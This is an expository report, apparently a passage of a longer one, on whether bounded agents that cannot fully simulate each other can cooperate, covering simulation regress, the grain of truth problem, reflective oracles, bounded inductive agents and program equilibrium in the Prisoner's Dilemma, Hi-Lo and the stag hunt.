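# Cooperation between bounded agents that cannot fully simulate each other

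## The question, the games and the tests

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A firm setting a price does better if it knows what its rival will charge, and a driver meeting another on a narrow road needs to know which way the other will swerve. Usually the other party is trying to make the same kind of prediction. If Alice's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do, and Bob's on what he expects Alice to do, then to predict Bob she must predict his prediction of her, which depends on his prediction of her prediction of him, and so on with no obvious end. This is the regress of mutual prediction.

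Much of classical game theory avoids the regress by assuming that players can reproduce each other's reasoning in full, however long it is. Real players, whether people, companies or computer programs, cannot do this because they are bounded agents, meaning decision-makers with limited time, memory or (if they reason by formal proof) proof length. The question is whether there is still a consistent theory of how two such agents should cooperate when neither can fully simulate the other. Many of the exact results concern computer programs, because a program's text determines how it behaves and another program can read that text.

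### Three games

The rest of this report uses three small games. In each, two players choose between two options at the same time, without talking, and play only once. Each pair of numbers gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| Game | Option X | Option Y | Both X | X against Y | Y against X | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
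| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each.

The players in Hi-Lo have no conflict of interest. They gain only by matching, they always receive the same payoff, and both prefer matching on Hi.

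The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma because the two games have the same payoffs when the players choose differently. But defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3, whereas hunting hare when the other player hunts stag lowers it from 4 to 3.

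The standard tool for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium. A strategy is an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. A best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other, so no player gains by changing only their own. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same definition to players who submit programs instead of actions.

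The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Hi-Lo has three: both play Hi, both play Lo, or each plays Hi with probability 1/3. In the third, each player expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Hi and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Lo, so neither has a reason to change, though the payoff is poor. The stag hunt also has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 3/4. At that probability, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as hunting hare. A player should therefore hunt stag only if they think the partner is more than 75% likely to do so.

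Cooperation benefits a player only if it yields more than the player can secure without any help. That amount is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma (by defecting), 3 in the stag hunt (by hunting hare) and, on average, 2/3 in Hi-Lo (by playing Hi a third of the time).

### Why two exact simulators never finish

The obvious way for one program to predict another is to run it. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that receives the other's code, runs that code to completion on the input it would actually face, and then answers.

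Suppose Alice's program halts after *a* steps. Those steps include every step of Bob's program, plus at least one more to produce Alice's own answer. So Bob's program also halts, after *b* ≤ *a* − 1 steps. But Bob's program has to run Alice's to the end in the same way, so *a* ≤ *b* − 1. Together, these give *a* ≤ *a* − 2, which no finite number satisfies. Alice's program therefore never halts, and by the same argument neither does Bob's.

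The observation appears throughout the literature on programs that read each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it as the first difficulty with the natural idea of predicting the opponent and playing a best response. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, reports that Moshe Tennenholtz, whose 2004 model started much of this work, avoided the problem by banning loops from the programs.

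The argument is about the number of computational steps, so faster computers do not help. Payoffs do not matter either, since two exact simulators hang in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hi-Lo, even though they want the same outcome in Hi-Lo.

The argument rules out only the pairing in which each program must fully simulate the other before answering. A simulator facing a program that does not simulate will finish normally. A program may also sometimes answer at random without simulating first, or it may predict its opponent's output by a quicker method than running it. For example, anyone who reads a program consisting of the single instruction "cooperate" knows what it will output.

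Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined when programs never halt, and consider only programs that do. Fortnow gives zero to a player whose program runs forever, and gives a player who halts against such a program the best payoff their action could have brought. Under his rule, two players who simulate each other exactly both get zero. This is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by giving up the simulation. For example, if Alice's program defects immediately, Bob's simulation of it ends, his program halts, and Alice gets at least 1, minus a small penalty for computing time.

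### A time limit and a default action

A bounded agent cannot simulate another agent indefinitely. The simplest fix is to let each program simulate the other for at most *N* steps, then take a preset action if the simulation has not finished.

Both programs now halt, but at most one can finish its simulation, because the one that finishes must take more steps than the other. If the limits are equal, neither finishes and both take their defaults. If Alice's limit is sufficiently larger than Bob's, Bob's program runs out of time and takes its default, while Alice's has enough steps to finish its simulation, correctly predict that default and respond to it.

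When two programs with equal limits each copy whatever action they see the other take, the simulations contribute nothing to the result, which depends only on the programs' defaults. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earn 2 each if both default to cooperation and 1 each if both default to defection. In Hi-Lo, they earn 2 each if both default to Hi, and nothing if one defaults to Hi and the other to Lo. The programmers who set the defaults are therefore playing the original game, and each still has to guess what the other will choose.

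A cooperative default is also dangerous. Bob can write a program that wastes time until Alice's limit has passed and then defects, which earns him 3 and leaves her with 0. Careful programmers will therefore default to defection, and two of them will get mutual defection.

Something like this happened in an online contest in which 21 programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's code and ten seconds to answer. According to the discussion in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, several of the programs that simulated their opponents ran a timer and defected on any opponent that took too long. One entrant, Quinn, had his program sleep for nine seconds before defecting on almost everybody, so that programs that tried to run it would use up their own time. In the single official round, it scored 33 points and the winner scored 39. The top three programs ignored the opponent's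 code and acted at random. When a commenter reran the contest 100 times, Quinn's program came first with a mean of 37.08. The field was small and amateur, and some entries had bugs, so the ranking is weak evidence about good strategy in general, though the contest is better evidence that entrants will use a time limit against their opponents.

The limit on proof length can also change the outcome. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that searches for a proof, up to a set number of characters long, that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. Against a program that always defects, a limit of 10 characters is too short for any proof, so the searcher cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Two proof-searching programs don't necessarily reach their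 length limits without finding a proof, even though two simulators run out of time. The section on cooperation by proof explains why.

Another way to model a bounded agent is to lower its payoff as it computes more, instead of setting a fixed limit. Fortnow multiplies a player's payoff by δ, a number just below 1, for every step of computation, so an extra minute reduces the payoff a little instead of turning success into failure. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that a game in which computation lowers payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium, although they also give conditions under which one must exist. A theorist therefore cannot solve the game for ideal players and then add the bound.

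### Prediction, incentive and selection

Even if the players could predict each other reliably and with little computation, that would not be enough to produce cooperation in all three games. The regress is only one of three separate problems, though discussions often treat them as one.

The problem of prediction is the regress that arises when agents model each other, whether they are learning agents or programs that run each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for agents that learn together. The framework starts from the point that, to model others accurately, an agent must account for the beliefs they are forming about it. Whether two such agents can both have correct beliefs depends on a condition called the grain of truth, which the next section covers.

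Perfect foresight doesn't remove the incentive to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an infallible oracle tells Alice, before she moves, that Bob will cooperate. She gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she still does better by defecting. If the oracle tells her that Bob will defect, she should defect as well. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, a player can find the best response in this game without knowing anything about the opponent, and two players who find it end in mutual defection.

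Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, replace the oracle with a machine that runs both agents' code against each other once and shows the real agents the result before they choose. The simulated agents have no such machine, so there is no regress. Each real agent can now follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other cooperated in the simulation", but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. An agent that has seen a simulation knows that it is in the real game and that its choice cannot affect the other's, so it defects. They compare the setting to a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

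This argument holds only if Bob's action stays the same whatever Alice does. If his choice depends on his prediction of hers, she may lose his cooperation by defecting, which changes the comparison between her options. Several proposed remedies, including readable commitments, work by creating this dependence.

The remaining problem is selection. In Hi-Lo nobody has any incentive to betray anybody, but standard reasoning implies only that Alice should play Hi if she expects Hi and Lo if she expects Lo. If both players expect Lo, both play Lo, both expectations come true, and neither player can do better alone. Most people feel sure that Hi is the right answer, but it is hard to find a premise about individually rational players from which this follows.

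The stag hunt makes selection harder because hare is the safer choice. A player who is 70% confident that the partner will hunt stag expects 2.8 from stag and is certain of 3 from hare, so hare is the better choice even though both players would prefer to hunt stag together. The partner may reason the same way, and each player's doubt then gives the other a reason to doubt.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction between incentive and selection in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, where they list aligning incentives and resolving coordination problems as separate ways that institutions support cooperation. Solving one of these problems can easily create the other. If the same two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma without a known last round, and care enough about the future, cooperation can become an equilibrium, but permanent defection remains one too. A folk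 theorem is a result that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they can secure alone, and repeated games usually have a vast number of such outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld say equilibrium selection is understudied and relevant to all the routes to cooperation they survey. They cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs, although better equilibria were available. They also warn that if each player aims for the equilibrium that suits them slightly better, the players may not reach any equilibrium.

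### Five tests

An account of cooperation can do well on one of these problems without addressing the others, so the five tests below set out in advance what a coherent account would have to achieve. They were written for this report and are not an established standard, though two of them use definitions from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

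1. *Consistency.* What each player believes about the other has to fit what the other actually does, including what the other does because of its own beliefs. "Each player simulates the other completely and then answers" fails, since no pair of finite runs fits the description.

2. *Cost.* A bounded agent must be able to carry out the reasoning. Fortnow's example of a theory that fails is chess, where equilibrium calls for perfect play. If no fast method for perfect play exists, a player who pays for computing time would do better to resign at once than to search the whole game.

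3. *Breadth.* The account has to work with partners built differently. Barasz and colleagues call cooperation robust when it does not require the two programs to have identical code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is not robust in this sense: as Cooper and colleagues note, it and a slightly different version by another author will defect on each other.

4. *Safety.* The account must not leave a player open to exploitation. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues define an agent as unexploitable if there is no opponent with which it cooperates while that opponent defects. The nearest thing in the stag hunt is hunting stag alone, for 0 instead of a certain 3, although the partner who hunts hare gains nothing by it. In Hi-Lo the test has little to do, because a mismatch costs both players the same.

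5. *Selection.* The account has to pick the good outcome, not merely permit it. It should lead suitable partners to mutual cooperation, to Hi and to stag, and in the stag hunt it should also explain where the necessary confidence in the partner comes from. Nash equilibrium by itself fails this test in Hi-Lo, since it permits Lo as readily as Hi.

Each test is easy to pass on its own. A program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes almost no computation, needs no beliefs about its opponent and cannot be exploited, but it scores only 1 against another program that always defects. A program that always cooperates takes just as little computation and achieves mutual cooperation with any partner that cooperates with it, however that partner is built. But an opponent that reads its code can safely defect, scoring 3 and leaving it with 0.

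## Whether two reasoners can hold correct beliefs about each other

Exact simulation fails the consistency test because neither program ever finishes. Even players with unlimited computing power could still have difficulty holding correct beliefs about each other, as a puzzle with only one agent shows.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a puzzle called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An artificial agent chooses between two options, Safe and Risky. Safe pays 1/2 for certain. Risky pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses Safe, and 0 if it chooses Risky.

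Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows, and always takes the option worth more. Its program is deterministic, so the agent can deduce in advance what the program will choose. If the program chooses Safe, then Risky is worth 1, so the agent takes Risky. If the program chooses Risky, then Risky is worth 0, so the agent takes Safe. In both cases the agent does the opposite of what it knew it would do, which is a contradiction. So no agent facing this offer can be all three of deterministic, logically omniscient and optimal.

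Oesterheld and colleagues concede that the offer is extreme and say they chose it for simplicity. But players who predict each other are in a similar position. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice knows that Bob will show heads, she shows heads, and if Bob knows that, he shows tails. For any pair of definite choices, the losing player would switch if they knew the other's choice.

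Assuming omniscience also leads to bad recommendations for an agent with limited time. Suppose one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π (either 0 or 1) and another pays 0.6. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected payoff given its beliefs, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly, but nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. An agent that can't predict the digit better than chance should value the first option at 0.5 and take the 0.6, but a theory that assumes omniscience can't produce that answer.

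### The grain of truth

Players may not need to know each other's strategies from the start if they can learn them. Learning takes repetition, so most of this section concerns games that the same two players play repeatedly. In these games, a strategy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for actions, after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the partner might be using. The player updates these probabilities after every round and plays a best response to them.

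In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that if rational players in a repeated game have beliefs compatible with the strategies actually in use, they come to predict each other accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The condition is usually stated as a "grain of truth", which means that each player's prior must give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

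A grain of truth is enough for Alice to learn to predict Bob's moves. If she gives his true strategy a probability of *w*, then the probability she gives to any sequence of his moves is at least *w* times the probability his true strategy gives it. If her forecasts kept going badly wrong, the ratio of her probability to the true one would shrink towards zero, but it can't fall below *w*, so her large errors must become rare. If *w* is one in a million, she still learns, but more slowly.

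The condition is hard to meet for both players at once. Alice's prior has to include Bob's strategy, which is his best response to his own prior. Bob's prior has to include Alice's strategy, which is her best response to hers. This is the regress of mutual prediction again. One way to stop the regress is to find a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. The grain of truth problem is to find such a set that is large enough to be interesting.

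*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from Kalai and Lehrer, which uses a set of rules for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one for each *t* from 0 to ∞. Rule *t* cooperates for the first *t* rounds and defects from then on, but switches to permanent defection earlier if anyone defects. Rule 0 therefore always defects, and rule ∞ cooperates for as long as the partner does.

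Whatever prior a player has over these rules, the best response is also one of them. Once either player has defected, the partner will defect forever, so defecting is best. Until then, the player only has to decide when to stop cooperating.

Suppose the payoffs are those from the last section and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so that a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that Alice gives rule ∞ a probability of 1/2, and rules 0, 1, 2 and so on probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If she defects, she gets at most 12 from that point on (3 immediately, then 1 per round). If she cooperates until Bob defects, she gets 20 against rule ∞ and at least 9 against any other rule, for an expected value of at least 14.5, so she cooperates. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, she is 97% sure of rule ∞ and has a stronger reason to continue than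 when she started. If Bob has the same prior, they cooperate forever.

Now suppose each player assigns 90% probability to rule 1, which cooperates once and then defects, nearly all the rest to rule ∞, and a tiny probability to every other rule. Defecting immediately is worth about 12 and any other plan at most about 11.2, so both defect in every round. Each predicts the first round wrongly and all later rounds correctly, so they learn to predict each other, as the theorem implies. The grain of truth is present in both cases, and whether the players cooperate depends only on their priors.

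Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the example also breaks down if the set includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A player who suspects that the partner is playing tit-for-tat may have reason to resume cooperation after a defection. None of the other rules does that, so the best response is then outside the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts.

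### Why open-minded beliefs are not enough

Broadening the priors so that both players rule out very little does not guarantee that each will consider the other's best response possible. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, describes the hope that it would, and that learning would follow, but he found an obstacle. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result. In a large class of repeated games, if players can learn to forecast the strategies they anticipate and those strategies are varied enough, then neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

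Wyeth and colleagues restate the result as four properties that no set of strategies can have together in these games.

- *Learnability.* Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry.* If a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- *Purity.* For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is also a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
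- *Consistency.* Each player always has a best response, or very nearly one, in the set. (This is a narrower requirement than the consistency test.)

Matching pennies shows how these properties conflict. Suppose Alice, who wins when the pennies match, has a deterministic best response, S, in the set. Caution and symmetry ensure that the set also contains a strategy for Bob that always shows the side S does not show. If Bob plays it, Alice loses every round. Learnability means that she eventually predicts his moves, and her best response is then to match them. But S keeps mismatching them, so it was not a best response. Purity extends the argument to randomising strategies. A randomising strategy can be optimal only if the actions it might take are about equally good. Purity supplies a deterministic strategy that picks from those actions, so that strategy is also nearly optimal, and the argument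 applies to it.

The result covers games that meet two conditions. First, no action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the partner does. Second, a player who must commit to one fixed action can guarantee less than a player who responds to the partner's strategy. Of the three games, only Hi-Lo meets both conditions. A fixed action in Hi-Lo guarantees 0, while a player who can anticipate the partner's strategy can get more. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the first condition because defecting is always better. The stag hunt fails the second because hunting hare guarantees 3, and a player who knows the partner will hunt hare can't do better than that.

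So the conflict between prediction and optimal play can arise even in a game where nobody gains by being unpredictable, because a prior that is cautious in Nachbar's sense doesn't depend on the partner's motives. It has to allow for the possibility that Bob mismatches Alice in every round, even though this lowers his own payoff.

Correct beliefs are still possible. If two players are each certain that the other will play Hi, both play Hi as a best response, and both beliefs are correct. But Nachbar's result undermines the idea that players can reach that position just by keeping an open mind and learning. Their beliefs must largely fit together before play begins.

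*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012; result first published in 2001) drops all restrictions on priors and learning rules and instead assumes that players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In its example, two people play matching pennies every day for small prizes. One player wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. The other wins a coke or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

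If Alice is certain that Bob will show tails, she shows tails. If Bob predicts this, he shows heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Both can therefore be right only if at least one of them intends to randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected value. For example, if Bob thinks Alice will show heads with probability 0.127, he randomises only if his payoffs make him indifferent at exactly that probability. Foster and Young assume that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before the first round. After any given history, Bob could have reached only finitely many predictions, so the probability of an exact tie is zero, and at least one player predicts badly in every round.

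The argument as given assumes that players care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, proving that in some games, with probability one, some player never learns to predict. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. An outside observer might still see regular behaviour, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can approach those of the equilibrium while the players go on predicting badly.

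It is less clear how much this matters for cooperation. The proof depends on perfect rationality, since a player who only slightly favoured a slightly better option would randomise even when the options were not exactly tied. The example also depends on the players' interests conflicting so that no pair of definite choices is stable. All three games in this report have a stable pair, such as Hi against Hi, so two players can make definite predictions about each other and both be right.

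### An oracle that can toss a coin

In both the Adversarial Offer and matching pennies, a definite prediction leads to behaviour that makes it false. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument. The argument is weaker when the prediction can be a probability, and reflective oracles rely on this.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions immediately. Leike and colleagues define a query to a reflective oracle as a program, an input and a number *p*. The oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. For a program that always halts, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. The program in the query may itself use the oracle, so Alice's program can query the oracle about Bob's program,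 which queries it about Alice's, and neither has to run the other. If a program might never halt, the oracle treats the probability of not halting as if it belonged to one output or the other.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *r* is less than 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes and *r* should be 1. If *r* is greater than 1/2, the oracle should always answer no and *r* should be 0. The only consistent value, or fixed point, is *r* = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

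An agent that used the oracle in this way on the Adversarial Offer would take Safe half the time. If a separate run of the program, with fresh coin tosses, determines what Risky pays, then Risky pays 1/2 on average, the same as Safe, and the agent's beliefs are correct. If that run repeats the agent's own tosses, Risky pays 0 every time the agent takes it, and the agent's average payoff falls to 1/4. Randomising therefore helps only if the environment can't predict the coin tosses. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but they find it odd for a theory of choice to depend on this.

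In Hi-Lo, the oracle's answers determine which equilibrium is played. A player does better with Hi if the partner plays Hi with probability greater than 1/3. Suppose each program asks the oracle whether the other's probability of playing Hi exceeds 1/3, then plays Hi if the answer is yes and Lo if it is no. The oracle can correctly answer yes to both or no to both, or it can randomise so that each plays Hi exactly a third of the time. These are the three equilibria from the last section, and nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle favours Hi.

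### What the oracle makes possible, and at what cost

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes every computable strategy and, as the grain of truth requires, best responses to beliefs about the set itself. Ties need care because a program that estimates the values of two actions more and more precisely can never establish that they are exactly equal. Instead, the program can query the oracle about a second program, designed to output 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when the first action is better. If there is a tie, the oracle may return either answer, and either action is optimal.

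Wyeth and colleagues use this set to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which they say the 2016 paper did not fully do. They consider a computable game repeated forever, in which players know their own payoffs and see all past actions. Each player has a prior that covers the whole set and plays a best response to it. With probability one, their play eventually comes to closely resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy, and continues to do so. This holds for every positive ε, though it may take longer when ε is smaller. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

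Both papers also cover players who don't know what game they are in. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here because a wrong move may do permanent damage, so they avoid experiments that would have corrected their beliefs. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches one.

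These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because they don't satisfy all of the theorems' premises. Wyeth and colleagues' set lacks Nachbar's purity property. It contains a strategy that in round *t* queries the oracle about the *t*-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite, so no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate it in every round. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that vary over a continuous range, but this set is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also complete programs that never halt in ways that produce the exact ties that rational randomising requires. Anyone who thinks that real tastes vary continuously can still accept Foster and Young's conclusion.

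All the players must also use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can break ties differently, so two players with different oracles could make different predictions about the same program. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Assuming a shared oracle means assuming much of the coordination that a theory of cooperation should explain.

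No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that some program produces a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. They compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm" because it can be stopped at any time and still give an answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to know how long that is.

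Their construction builds a table of answers in stages. At stage *k*, the table covers the first *k* queries, gives each answer as a multiple of 1/2^*k*, and has to agree with what the programs in those queries do in *k* steps. There are more than 10^30 possible tables at stage 10, although the search need not visit them all. An agent with a fixed budget could stop the search and act on the table it had, but it would not know how large the table's errors were. Limit-computability is still an achievement, since some idealised agents lack it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent for unknown environments, is not limit-computable, though nearly optimal approximations to it are. But the cost test requires reasoning that a bounded agent can complete, and this construction is far from meeting that requirement. Programs that search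 for proofs use Löb's theorem to avoid the diagonal argument with less computation, as a later section explains.

Even with the oracle, players can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium without cooperating. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and two players who settle on it predict each other perfectly. The same is true of players who always play Lo or always hunt hare. If players barely care about the future, mutual defection is the only outcome the theorem allows in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The convergence results concern prediction and don't solve the problems of incentive and selection.

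### Doing without a full model of the partner

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent's prior include the truth. They propose "boundedly rational inductive agents". Such an agent faces an endless series of decisions, and in each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. It doesn't have to include an explanation of why the reward should be that high, or any description of the partner.

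The theory uses three definitions.

- *No overestimation.* The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If the estimates minus the rewards over the first *T* rounds add up to *L*, then *L*/*T* must have a limit of zero or less.
- *Test sets.* A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The record of the hypothesis is the sum of reward minus promise over those rounds.
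- *Coverage.* The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record, read at the rounds of rejection, falls towards minus infinity.

An agent qualifies if it does not overestimate and it covers every hypothesis on its list. Covering a hypothesis means that the agent may keep rejecting its high promises only if it also keeps testing them and finding them false.

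One hypothesis about the Adversarial Offer always recommends Safe and promises 1/2. Safe always pays 1/2, so the hypothesis's record stays at exactly 0 on any test set. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimate is at least 1/2 in all but finitely many rounds. Because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the long run. Risky pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose Safe in a share of rounds that approaches 100%.

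If a hypothesis recommends Risky and promises 1, the agent has to keep testing it, because 1 is more than the agent's estimate. Every test yields 0 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, so the rejections are justified, and the tests can become rare enough not to affect the average. The contradiction from the start of this section never arises, because the agent doesn't need to know what Risky would have yielded in the rounds when it chose Safe.

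A bounded agent can carry this out. In Oesterheld and colleagues' method, the agent holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The agent takes the highest bid as its estimate and follows that hypothesis's recommendation. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so one that promises too much loses wealth. Small allowances ensure that every hypothesis can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The procedure takes only slightly more time than running the hypotheses.

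However, the agent does need more computing time than its hypotheses. If it needed only as much, one of them could work out the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the promise. Two such agents with the same time limit therefore cannot be on each other's lists of hypotheses. Bayesian players in this position would lack a grain of truth. Here it does no harm, because the agents judge promises of reward, not descriptions of the partner.

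Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for repeated games between two of these agents. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than they could guarantee with a single fixed action, there are two agents that meet the definition and whose long-run play comes as close as desired to that pattern. The payoff a player can guarantee this way is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 in Hi-Lo and 3 in the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such pattern.

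The proof shows how cooperation can survive among agents that only want a high reward in the current round. Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate in nearly every round and both estimate their reward at 1.9. (Dividing all the payoffs by 3 would fit them to the theory's range of 0 to 1 without changing the argument.) In a few rounds, which they pick jointly at random, one of them tests hypotheses that predict a reward above 1.9 while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and get 3" is therefore tested only against a defector. Each test yields 1 instead of 3, so the hypothesis's record falls by 2 each time and the agent may reject it.

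This result is notable because other well-known learning methods, including fictitious play (responding to the partner's past frequencies) and regret minimisation, always end in mutual defection in this game. But the theorem shows only that cooperating pairs exist. The agents in the proof share a source of randomness, and each knows when to punish the other's tests, so whoever designed them has already coordinated them. The theorem also allows play arbitrarily close to permanent defection and, in Hi-Lo, always playing Lo or even failing to match in most rounds, so it doesn't help with selection. All its guarantees hold only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, so they don't cover any particular round or a game played once. The agents are also myopic by definition, so they aim for the best reward in the present round and ignore how their choice affects later ones.

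Infra-Bayesian agents stay closer to the Bayesian approach but need only partial models of the partner. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some of the partner's behaviour and leave the rest open. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case expected payoff. Suppose Alice believes only that Bob will play Hi with probability at least 0.6. In Hi-Lo, Hi is worth at least 1.2 to her, while Lo could be worth nothing, so she plays Hi without knowing anything else about him. Such a limited claim can be true of a partner far more complex than Alice, so the grain-of-truth condition is much easier to meet. Supporters conjecture that such agents will do better than ordinary Bayesians in repeated games, but this is not a proven result about cooperation. Planning for the worst case can also prevent cooperation. If Alice has the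 same belief about Bob in the stag hunt, stag guarantees her an expected payoff of only 2.4, so she hunts hare.

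## Commitment to a rule the other player can read

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice has a reason to defect even if she can predict Bob perfectly, as long as her choice has no effect on his. She can affect his choice if she commits to a rule she cannot change, instead of choosing an action, and lets Bob's rule take account of hers. Shops do something similar when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price.

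With the payoffs used here, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If Alice cooperates with probability *x* and Bob with probability *y*, her expected payoff is 1 + 2*y* − *x*. She does best with *x* = 0 when *y* is fixed, but with *x* = 1 if every increase in *x* raises *y* by more than half as much.

### Program equilibrium and the exact copy

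In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's text and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The programs' outputs have to be final, because if Bob could override his program after Alice's had read it, he would defect.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Kovarik and colleagues credit this idea to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Tennenholtz (2004), among others. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with the general concept and Tennenholtz with developing it formally.

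If Alice and Bob both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program detects the difference and defects, so Bob gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, and the same holds for Alice, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Comparing the two texts takes little time, and neither program has to simulate the other. Nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates in return.

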